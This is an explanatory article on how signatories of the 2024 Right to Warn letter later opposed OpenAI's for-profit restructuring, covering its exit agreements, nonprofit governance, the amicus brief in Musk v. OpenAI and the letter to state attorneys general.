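# Right to Warn signatories and the opposition to OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

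## The 2024 letter, OpenAI's nonprofit, and who signed what

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published on 4 June 2024. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They wanted companies to let staff speak about the risks of AI without retaliation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in December 2024 it proposed that the nonprofit should stop running the business. In April 2025 four of the signatories (Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright) joined eight other former OpenAI employees in asking a federal court to let them argue against the plan. Hilton and Kokotajlo also signed *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025 on altered terms. According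 to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business.

One sentence in the 2024 letter is in tension with what the four men did next, so the two campaigns are less alike than the shared names suggest. This section goes through what the men asked for in the letter.

### What the signatories asked for in 2024

The 2024 letter argued that AI companies hold information outsiders lack about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work, and how serious the various kinds of harm might be. It said companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the signatories did not trust every company to volunteer it. Without effective government oversight, they argued, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold a company to account, but confidentiality agreements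 stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. They said whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not covered by existing rules. Those risks ranged from manipulation to human extinction through loss of control of AI systems.

They asked companies to commit to four principles:

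1. No agreement that forbids risk-related criticism of the company, and no punishment of critics through money they have already earned.
2. A verifiably anonymous channel for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also go to the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

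The request about confidential information goes furthest. The signatories wanted staff to stay free to go public until their company had a proper anonymous channel, but accepted that staff should try that channel first once it existed.

On the day the letter was published, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. That would be a fair complaint about an alarm, but it is weaker here because the letter protested the suppression of such details, and people under confidentiality agreements could hardly disclose them.

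The letter addresses advanced AI companies in general and names OpenAI only in the signatories' affiliations. But a month later two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the signatories had announced in the letter that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", words that do not appear in it.

Early in the Right to Warn letter, the signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were sufficient to change this. They did not say whose structures they meant, but OpenAI's is an obvious candidate. Both OpenAI (2024), writing six months later in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, and the opponents of the restructuring, in the April letter, called OpenAI's structure "bespoke".

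Four people who had signed the 2024 letter, which called bespoke governance insufficient, were defending part of that governance in court ten months later. The two positions are consistent, since an insufficient safeguard can still be worth keeping. But in 2024 the signatories had put their hopes in employees' freedom to speak and in government oversight. Their letter doesn't explain why nonprofit control would be worth defending, so the case for it had to come from somewhere else.

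### The exit agreements

The request about criticism followed a report in Vox on 17 May 2024, in which the journalist Kelsey Piper described the papers that OpenAI gave to departing employees. The papers included a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids the employee to criticise the company. In a passage that the programmer Willison quotes, Piper wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed was a breach of it. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a financial stake in the company that "vests" (becomes the employee's own) over time. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

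Companies often pay departing employees extra for their silence. OpenAI's terms instead put at risk money that employees had already earned, a provision that AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) describes as severe and fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley. Employees also had to decide quickly whether to sign.

Altman apologised in a statement that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* recounts that within days Vox obtained documents containing the equity terms, which Altman and other senior executives had signed. His signature does not prove that he read the clause, but it makes it harder to believe that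 he didn't know about it.

OpenAI gave way on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI told former employees it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former staff from it, except those it had also agreed not to criticise.

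Twelve days before the 2024 letter was published, OpenAI had already conceded most of what the signatories would ask for on non-disparagement. The concession did not address confidentiality, and it was still unclear whether other companies would follow. Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a US senator, wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stopping staff from making legally protected reports to government.

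In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns, which partly met the signatories' requests. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, says OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to publish such a policy. OpenAI (2026) describes an anonymous "Integrity Line", open since April 2024, and a ban on retaliation, and confirms that staff may report to agencies such as the SEC. But the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of potential violations, and only certain issues may reach a committee of the board. The signatories had wanted an independent outside body as well.

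In the October 2024 version, OpenAI (2024) defined the AI safety category as violations of laws, regulation or company policies on safe development, testing or use. This is broader than whistleblower law because it includes the company's own rules, but it excludes dangers that no law or company policy yet covers, the sort the signatories had said they were most hampered in reporting. Disclosing trade secrets also remains forbidden, except in legally protected disclosures. Former staff had therefore gained the freedom to criticise OpenAI, but much less freedom to publish the evidence behind their criticism.

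### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to the December 2024 plan

The 2025 dispute turns on a corporate arrangement that OpenAI built in stages.

In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would try to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make a financial return. Its funders committed $1 billion. By OpenAI's later count, cash donations came to $137 million.

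The law binds a nonprofit of this kind to a charitable purpose. A version of OpenAI's articles of incorporation (the legal document that sets up a corporation) filed in 2020 gives that purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's directors have a fiduciary duty, which means they are legally required to act for that purpose and not for themselves or for investors. The public cannot easily sue if they fail. *Not for Private Gain* explains that enforcement falls to the attorneys general, the states' chief law officers, of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets.

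In 2018 OpenAI added a Charter stating the principles by which it would pursue its mission. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also includes an unusual promise, the stop-and-assist commitment. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI's more recent principles omit this promise (Euronews, 2026).

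OpenAI came to think that progress depended on vast computing power, and by 2019 it estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion, far more than donors would give. It created a subsidiary that could take investment, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, the profit cap, and everything above it would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion.

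Besides the cap, which settled who would get the money, OpenAI had rules about who would make the decisions. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake in the business at any one time. Members with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake.

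On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to replace this structure. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, in this case OpenAI's mission. The PBC would "run and control" the business and issue ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive some of those shares, at a value set by independent advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. It would no longer control the company trying to build AGI.

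OpenAI's reasons were mostly financial. It needed more capital than it had imagined, and at that scale investors wanted conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness". The company also argued that the old structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of the mission's funders, and that the change would make the nonprofit one of the best resourced in history.

Much of the later argument is about whether the mission takes priority over profit. The 2019 structure required directors to put the mission first, but under the plan the PBC's directors would balance it against profit. According to the April letter, only shareholders would be able to sue if they thought the balance was wrong.

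The 2024 signatories had suspected that bespoke structures were too weak to restrain a company with money at stake. OpenAI, by contrast, was now saying that its own structure made it harder to raise money. If so, the structure was restraining the company in some way, which is a reason to keep it. But investors may have been put off only by the profit cap, and not by the nonprofit's control.

### The signatories

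Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, according to the April letter. Futurism describes him as an alignment researcher, someone who works on making AI systems behave as people intend. Daniel Kokotajlo was a governance researcher there from 2022 to 2024. Fortune (2024) reported his estimate that nearly half of the staff who had focused on long-term risks left within several months that year. William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright had both left by 4 June 2024, when they signed the Right to Warn letter as former employees. Both belonged to the group of twelve described in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025), most of whom had held titles in AI safety and alignment research or in policy.

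That group submitted an amicus brief on 11 April 2025 in a suit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. An amicus brief comes from someone who is not a party to the case, and a judge may accept or refuse it. The April letter went to the attorneys general on 17 April and became public on 23 April. In August 2025, more than a hundred people and organisations signed another letter, which asked OpenAI to disclose more about its plans.

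| Named signatory of the 2024 letter | Affiliation given in June 2024 | Brief, April 2025 | April letter, 2025 | August letter, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton | Formerly OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Futurism |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Formerly OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| William Saunders | Formerly OpenAI | Yes | No | Unconfirmed |
| Carroll Wainwright | Formerly OpenAI | Yes | No | Unconfirmed |
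| Daniel Ziegler | Formerly OpenAI | No | No | Unconfirmed |
| Ramana Kumar | Formerly Google DeepMind | No | No | Unconfirmed |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind, formerly Anthropic | No | No | Unconfirmed |

People marked "unconfirmed" in the table may or may not have signed. Encode (2025), an advocacy group whose general counsel was a lead author of the April letter, announced that nine former OpenAI team members had signed in August, but its release names none of the seven people in the table.

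At least four people signed both the 2024 letter and the brief. The number could be higher because six people, four of them then working at OpenAI and two who had already left, signed the letter anonymously, and any of them could be among the other eight former employees on the brief. Of the three scientists who endorsed the 2024 letter, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the April letter and Yoshua Bengio did not.

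SiliconANGLE (2025) reported Kumar and Nanda as signatories of the April letter, with the affiliations they had given in 2024, but neither man is on the letter's own list. Neither had given OpenAI as an employer in 2024, and all confirmed overlap between the 2024 letter and the 2025 documents comes from former OpenAI staff.

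## The former employees' brief in Musk v. OpenAI

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company that gave a reason to defend nonprofit control, which the 2024 Right to Warn letter had not done.

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in 2018 and launched a rival company, xAI, in 2023. Fortune (2025) reports that he first sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the suit in June without explanation, and filed a similar one in August. He alleged that OpenAI and Altman had abandoned the founding mission to develop AI for humanity's benefit. He also made antitrust claims, including that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had barred OpenAI's investors from funding rivals.

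In March 2025 the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring while the case went on. On 4 April she set an early trial for March 2026 and put the antitrust claims on hold (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). OpenAI countersued a few days later. On 11 April, before she had ruled on motions to dismiss Musk's claims, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked her to accept an amicus brief from the twelve former employees.

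### The case for nonprofit control

The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, some as technical staff and others as research or policy leads. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, they argued that nonprofit control was more than symbolic and had been a critical condition for their joining.

The twelve former employees alleged that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people who worried about AI safety, and that some of them had turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical. They pointed to an all-staff meeting in late 2020, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025). Altman also testified to the US Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI capped its investors' profits and that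 the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

The former employees therefore concluded that if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, it would "fundamentally violate its mission" and "breach the trust" of the employees, donors and others who had supported OpenAI because of its commitments (quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*).

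The complaint about broken trust is legally weaker, because disappointing staff does not by itself violate OpenAI's charitable purpose. But what leaders told recruits is good evidence of what they thought the mission required. If a company tells job candidates, staff and the Senate that a nonprofit is in charge, it can't easily later call this a detail of its financing.

The twelve also cited the stop-and-assist commitment as an example of why nonprofit control mattered. The commitment would take effect just when investors had most to lose by stopping. A nonprofit board could in principle order the company to honor it anyway, but the twelve wrote that shareholders would want the company to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". They concluded that OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to its promise under the December 2024 plan.

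I think that is a sound point about incentives, but it takes for granted that the nonprofit's board could have made the company stop.

The board fired Altman in 2023, but he was back in the job within days. Staff and investors would presumably resist halting a nearly finished AGI project far more than they resisted his firing. The episode supports the 2024 signatories' doubts about bespoke governance, though a board is still better placed with legal control it struggles to use than with none.

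### Markov's declaration

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, added his own three-page declaration. In it, he cited the exit agreements, the grievance behind the 2024 letter, as a reason to doubt OpenAI's whole mission.

According to Futurism, Altman had also denied at an all-hands meeting that he knew about the contested clause, just before Vox published the documents with his signature. Markov wrote that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees". Markov reasoned that if Altman had lied about the clause, he was very likely lying about other important matters, including OpenAI's commitment to its Charter. Markov came to see the Charter as a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff and put no real check on the company's growth. He said the restructuring plan convinced him further.

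The inference gets weaker with each step. Altman may not have read what he signed, and someone who lies to get through an embarrassing meeting can still be sincere about his company's purpose. Even if Altman never cared about the Charter, that would not show that OpenAI as a whole adopted it in 2018 as bait for recruits.

The restructuring plan is better evidence, and it doesn't depend on anyone's character. According to the twelve former employees, OpenAI had told its staff that nonprofit control was central, then proposed to drop that control when it made raising money harder. A growing need for capital could also explain the change, so the plan doesn't prove that the Charter was a facade "all along", as Markov put it. But an employee who joined because of the promise loses the same thing whether or not OpenAI originally meant it.

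Markov's declaration is also hard to reconcile with the brief. The twelve wanted to preserve nonprofit control partly because it made the Charter enforceable, but Markov said the Charter had never restrained OpenAI much. If he is right, the restructuring would have removed less of a restraint than the brief suggests. The two positions are consistent only if the nonprofit's legal power could restrain leaders who did not believe in the Charter. Markov seems to have thought it could, since he wrote on X that "the nonprofit needs to retain control of the for-profit".

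Markov, who made the most explicit argument connecting the two campaigns, is not among the named signatories of the 2024 letter and may have had no part in the first campaign. OpenAI's old exit terms are a more practical connection. Before the company dropped them in May 2024, a former employee could have lost vested equity by joining a brief like this one.

### What the four Right to Warn signatories said

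Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright were among the former employees who joined the brief. According to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* (2025), Kokotajlo and Saunders had previously warned of a "reckless" race for AI dominance, and Wainwright had said that people should not trust OpenAI "when it promises to do the right thing later". The excerpt does not date these remarks or include any from Hilton.

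As quoted, none of the remarks mentions the nonprofit. Wainwright's comes closest to the 2025 dispute, because OpenAI was asking people to believe that a PBC would keep pursuing the mission after the nonprofit gave up control. But the brief is much stronger evidence of the four men's views on the restructuring, because they all endorsed its claim that giving up that control would violate OpenAI's mission.

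Some former colleagues who did not join the brief criticised the plan separately. Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI, wrote that it was "not what I signed up for", The Decoder reports. Miles Brundage, who had led AI policy work there, warned that the nonprofit was gradually losing control.

### The objections about Anthropic and Musk

OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It told Goldman that it was turning its existing for-profit arm into a PBC, "the same structure as other AI labs like Anthropic" and xAI, and that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic.

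The twelve former employees objected that the nonprofit would lose control of the business. They had not accused OpenAI of planning to abolish the nonprofit, so the assurance about it did not address their complaint.

The comparison with Anthropic has more merit. If shareholders would push OpenAI to race and cut corners on safety, Anthropic's shareholders might do the same, and Markov had gone to work there anyway. He and any others who made that move must have found that risk tolerable or thought other things about a company mattered more. This weakens any general claim that only a nonprofit can be trusted to build AGI. It weakens the complaint about OpenAI less because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had a controlling nonprofit to give up. OpenAI had also used that nonprofit's control to recruit people, and it held assets for a charitable purpose.

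The former employees could also be accused of helping a competitor. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) presented the brief as support for Musk, who owned xAI and in February 2025 had led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI. OpenAI rejected the bid and, in its countersuit, accused him of having "tried every tool available to harm" the company. Even a delay could have helped him because, according to The Decoder, some of OpenAI's funding depended on completing the restructuring by the end of 2025.

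Markov answered that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". He told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity. That is decent evidence against a simple financial motive in his case, though he also worked for one of OpenAI's competitors. It is not evidence about the other eleven former employees.

The outcome the twelve sought matters more than their motives, since people with good motives can still help a rival. If the court had kept the nonprofit in charge, OpenAI would have continued to compete with xAI under a board that Musk did not control. He might have gained from OpenAI's difficulty in raising money, but that would be true of almost any successful challenge to the restructuring plan, whoever brought it.

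### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief on 1 May 2025, in her order on the motions to dismiss. She explained in one sentence that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues the motions raised.

On a motion to dismiss, the judge decides whether the plaintiff would have a legal claim if everything he alleged were true. She does not yet weigh evidence, so more of it would not help her decide. The twelve former employees mostly offered evidence of what OpenAI's leaders had told staff and when. If Musk wanted those facts before the court, his lawyers could call the former employees as witnesses later, and OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine them.

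The facts in the brief also fit Musk's case imperfectly, since his case depended heavily on what OpenAI's founders had promised him as a donor. He left the board in February 2018, and the twelve worked at OpenAI from that year onwards. They could describe what OpenAI had led them to believe, which was not necessarily what it had led Musk to believe.

The judge had been more receptive to the advocacy group Encode, accepting its brief although OpenAI had not consented to it. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) asked to support only the part of Musk's injunction request that sought to stop the restructuring. Encode argued, much as the twelve did, that the public had an interest in a nonprofit controlling this technology, but it offered no inside testimony.

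Timing probably explains much of the difference. A judge deciding on an injunction considers evidence and the public interest, so Encode was addressing a question she had to answer. The twelve filed about five weeks after she refused the injunction, when she had already answered it. They might have done better if they had filed the same material in December 2024, though a brief full of disputed facts could still have put her off.

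The judge refused the brief on procedural grounds and made no finding on whether nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission. The twelve former employees had still put their arguments on the public record and into the press, but they had no further part in the lawsuit as friends of the court.

### The verdict

In the same order the judge threw out some of Musk's claims, including false advertising, and let others, including fraud, continue. Four days later OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all, but Musk went ahead with the suit.

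In January 2026, the judge sent to trial Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use donated money for the purpose it was given for. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she considered the evidence unclear. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. He dropped the fraud claims in April (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). That left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the allegation that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had profited unfairly from the change to a for-profit structure.

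The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April and lasted three weeks. OpenAI argued that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and had sued because he could not control the company. Its lawyers also said that his donations were unconditional, according to The Decoder (2026). The safety concerns behind the former employees' brief were largely left out of the trial. Musk's lawyer asked what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had endorsed the 2024 letter, could discuss as a witness, and the judge replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial.

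On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered questions about the time limit and did not rule on the allegations themselves.

OpenAI therefore won without a ruling on whether it had betrayed its charitable purpose. The finding was about Musk's delay and did not address the question the twelve former employees had raised about the December 2024 plan, which was less than four months old when they filed their brief.

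Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him warning of "a precedent to loot charities". Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the date when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. His lawyers were preparing the appeal by 26 May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026), but it is unclear whether they have filed it. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that in July he won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims it had put on hold in 2025. Those claims concern OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft,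 and a ruling on them would not decide what OpenAI owes as a charity.

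## The April 2025 letter to the attorneys general

Six days after the twelve former employees filed their brief, a larger group wrote to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could act independently of Musk's lawsuit. In *Not for Private Gain*, the group asked them to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge, and said no payment to the nonprofit could make up for its loss of control.

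### Why the letter went to the attorneys general

The attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose, which matters because a charity has no shareholders to sue its directors. In an April opinion, the Delaware Courts (2026) restated the Delaware attorney general's responsibility to protect charities' beneficiaries.

Newsday reports that Jennings had already said in autumn 2024 that she would review any restructuring, and that Bonta's office had asked OpenAI for more information. Bonta had also just refused to let Musk sue OpenAI in California's name. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, his office noted that Musk seemed to have a personal and financial interest in OpenAI's assets. That would be harder to say about the April group. Geoffrey Hinton said he was glad of an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission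 "that does not involve Elon Musk", though some of the other signatories supported Musk's suit.

Obsolete names three main authors: Page Hedley, a lawyer who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018; Sunny Gandhi, the political director of Encode; and Tyler Whitmer, who runs Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Hedley was one of ten former OpenAI employees who signed. The others included Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry, all of whom had joined the brief. Other signatories included Lawrence Lessig, who had filed that brief; the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz; the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell; and groups such as the Center for Humane Technology.

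Earlier in April, more than 50 leaders of California nonprofits had petitioned Bonta to make sure OpenAI's nonprofit got a fair price. The letter to the attorneys general argued that this was the wrong request.

### The argument

The signatories argued that building AGI is only one way to pursue OpenAI's charitable purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI", and the Charter says the mission is fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to achieve it. OpenAI has not kept to this distinction consistently. Its countersuit against Musk (OpenAI, 2025) first gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, but a few paragraphs later called it "the mission to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity".

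If OpenAI's mission is to develop AGI, almost anything that helps it compete will serve that mission, but if the mission is a good outcome for humanity, OpenAI might sometimes serve it best by slowing down or helping a rival. The wording of the charitable purpose favours the signatories, but it doesn't make competitiveness irrelevant, and the Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective.

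They then argued that nonprofit control protects this purpose. Hedley gave an example in *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*, a podcast by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025). If investors want OpenAI to release a model next week but its safety tests need another two months, a board with a legal duty to the public can tell the investors to wait.

A footnote in *Not for Private Gain* contains some of the best evidence for this premise. In 2019 someone asked Brockman on the forum Hacker News why OpenAI hadn't become a public benefit corporation (PBC). He replied that OpenAI needed to write its own rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter and full control by the nonprofit. So Brockman, OpenAI's president, had considered the PBC form inadequate for the same reasons the signatories gave six years later. OpenAI was free to change its mind, but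 it owed the public an explanation of why those rules no longer mattered.

The signatories next claimed that a PBC's directors would owe the public no enforceable duty. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* largely supports this claim. Directors must weigh the stated public benefit, but they owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in it. An informed and disinterested decision satisfies their duties unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

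Shareholders who want to sue over the balance need at least 2% of the shares between them. At OpenAI's $300 billion valuation at the time, that would have been about $6 billion. If the company were listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares would be enough. Hedley told Frazier and colleagues that no PBC had ever been held to account for getting the balance wrong.

The signatories said that the shareholders able to sue would have strong financial reasons to push for profit. The nonprofit would be an exception. The December 2024 plan gave it a significant shareholding, and if that came to 2% or more, it could sue to protect the public interest, and an attorney general could press it to do so. But it would have to show that the directors had made a decision no sensible person would approve, so suing would be a poor substitute for being able to overrule them.

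Finally, the signatories argued that no sale price would let the nonprofit buy as much influence over AGI as it already had. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the money on other good causes. In 2015, Altman himself had proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

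The analogy works well against the plan OpenAI had announced, under which the nonprofit would fund work in health care, education and science, but less well against a nonprofit that spent its money on AI safety. Obsolete suggested that a truly independent body with $150 billion might do more for the mission by lobbying for binding safeguards on every AI company. Alan Rozenshtein put a similar case to Hedley, using a hypothetical sum of a trillion dollars. Hedley answered that donors who wanted a share of AI profits for charity could have invested in AI companies, and that a rich foundation could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

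Both answers are reasonable, but neither shows that control is worth more than any sum. Control of OpenAI gives the nonprofit no power over Google or any other developer, while spending large sums on policy might influence all of them. "No sale price" is therefore too strong as a general claim. The signatories needed only the narrower claim that OpenAI had proposed to give up control without showing how the nonprofit would use the proceeds to make AGI go well.

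### The use of *Oberly v. Kirby*

The letter's main legal authority is *Oberly v. Kirby*, a Delaware Supreme Court decision. Justice Walsh (1991) wrote that those who control a charitable corporation have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires*, meaning the corporation has no legal power to take it. In a footnote, he added that even approval by disinterested directors would not make such a transaction binding. The signatories argued that giving up control of AGI would fail this test.

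The case was about a family foundation with 80% of its assets in the shares of one company, Alleghany. The foundation's four directors, who also owned Alleghany shares, approved swapping the foundation's holding for American Express stock. Delaware's attorney general challenged the deal as unfair to the charity and lost. The court found that the foundation had bargained hard and done better than it could have elsewhere.

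The signatories took their test from a case in which the charity's directors passed it. Walsh also wrote that courts cannot second-guess the wisdom of charity directors' "facially valid decisions", and that the attorney general would bear the burden of proof if independent directors had approved a deal. OpenAI could have used both points in its defence.

But the facts differ in a way that helps the signatories. The Kirby foundation existed to hold investments and give away the profits, so swapping one set of shares for another did not affect its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit pursued its purpose largely through control of the company. A Pennsylvania case in the letter's footnotes is closer. The Hershey trust wanted to sell its controlling interest in Hershey Foods, the state's attorney general sued to stop it, and the court doubted that even a premium for control would be adequate compensation.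 That ruling doesn't bind Delaware or California. The attorneys general had a serious legal argument, but they could not have been sure of winning.

### The six safeguards

*Not for Private Gain* includes a table showing how the December 2024 plan would affect each of six safeguards. The version below adds the signatories' reasons.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | Proposed structure | Reason given |
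|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | PBC directors would have to weigh shareholders' financial interests |
| Leaders have a duty to the purpose that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | Only shareholders could sue over the balance |
| The nonprofit owns profits above the cap | Yes | Rumoured no | Investors had reportedly made funding conditional on removing the cap |
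| A majority of the board is independent | Yes | Unknown | OpenAI had not said whether the PBC would keep this commitment |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | It would presumably belong to the PBC and its investors |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown | OpenAI had not said, and a PBC could easily abandon it |

The signatories gave a flat "no" for only two of the six. They based their other entries on press reports, legal defaults, or what OpenAI had left unsaid. They were open about this, and they first asked the attorneys general to get OpenAI's answers to thirteen questions. These included who would own AGI, whether new investors' profits would be capped, and what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told the Senate that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission.

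The two definite losses were the most important, because the rest partly depend on them. A PBC could promise to keep an independent board, or to stop competing with a rival and assist it, but the public could not enforce the promise.

Ownership of AGI has received less attention than the profit cap. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology but not to AGI itself. The nonprofit could therefore have offered cheap access to AGI or even handed it to a government. The signatories cited reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing whether to remove this restriction.

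In a hypothetical case, an early investor puts in $1 million under a profit cap of 100 times the investment. If the investor's share of the profits comes to $60 million, the investor keeps it all. If the share comes to $500 million, the investor keeps $100 million and the nonprofit gets the remaining $400 million. In a company with ordinary shares and no cap, the investor keeps the full $500 million, and the nonprofit gains only on the shares it owns.

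So the cap would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, which its leaders expected AGI to bring about. The economist Luigi Zingales, who signed the letter, said in a statement that a cap of 100 times did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money. Hedley argued that investors' unhappiness with the cap was some evidence that it was a meaningful limit.

Those two arguments conflict, because OpenAI's complaint about the cap was weak if the cap did not put investors off, but OpenAI had a real problem if it did. The figure of 100 also applied only to the first investors. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its current caps, so outsiders can't tell how much the caps reduce its fundraising.

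### OpenAI's case and the signatories' answers

OpenAI's first argument was that it needed capital and staff. GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI. Its rivals could offer ordinary shares to investors and recruits. Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, told Frazier and colleagues that offering ordinary shares matters because most start-ups fail, so investors need huge profits from the few that succeed, and because good engineers compare an offer from OpenAI with what large technology companies would pay them.

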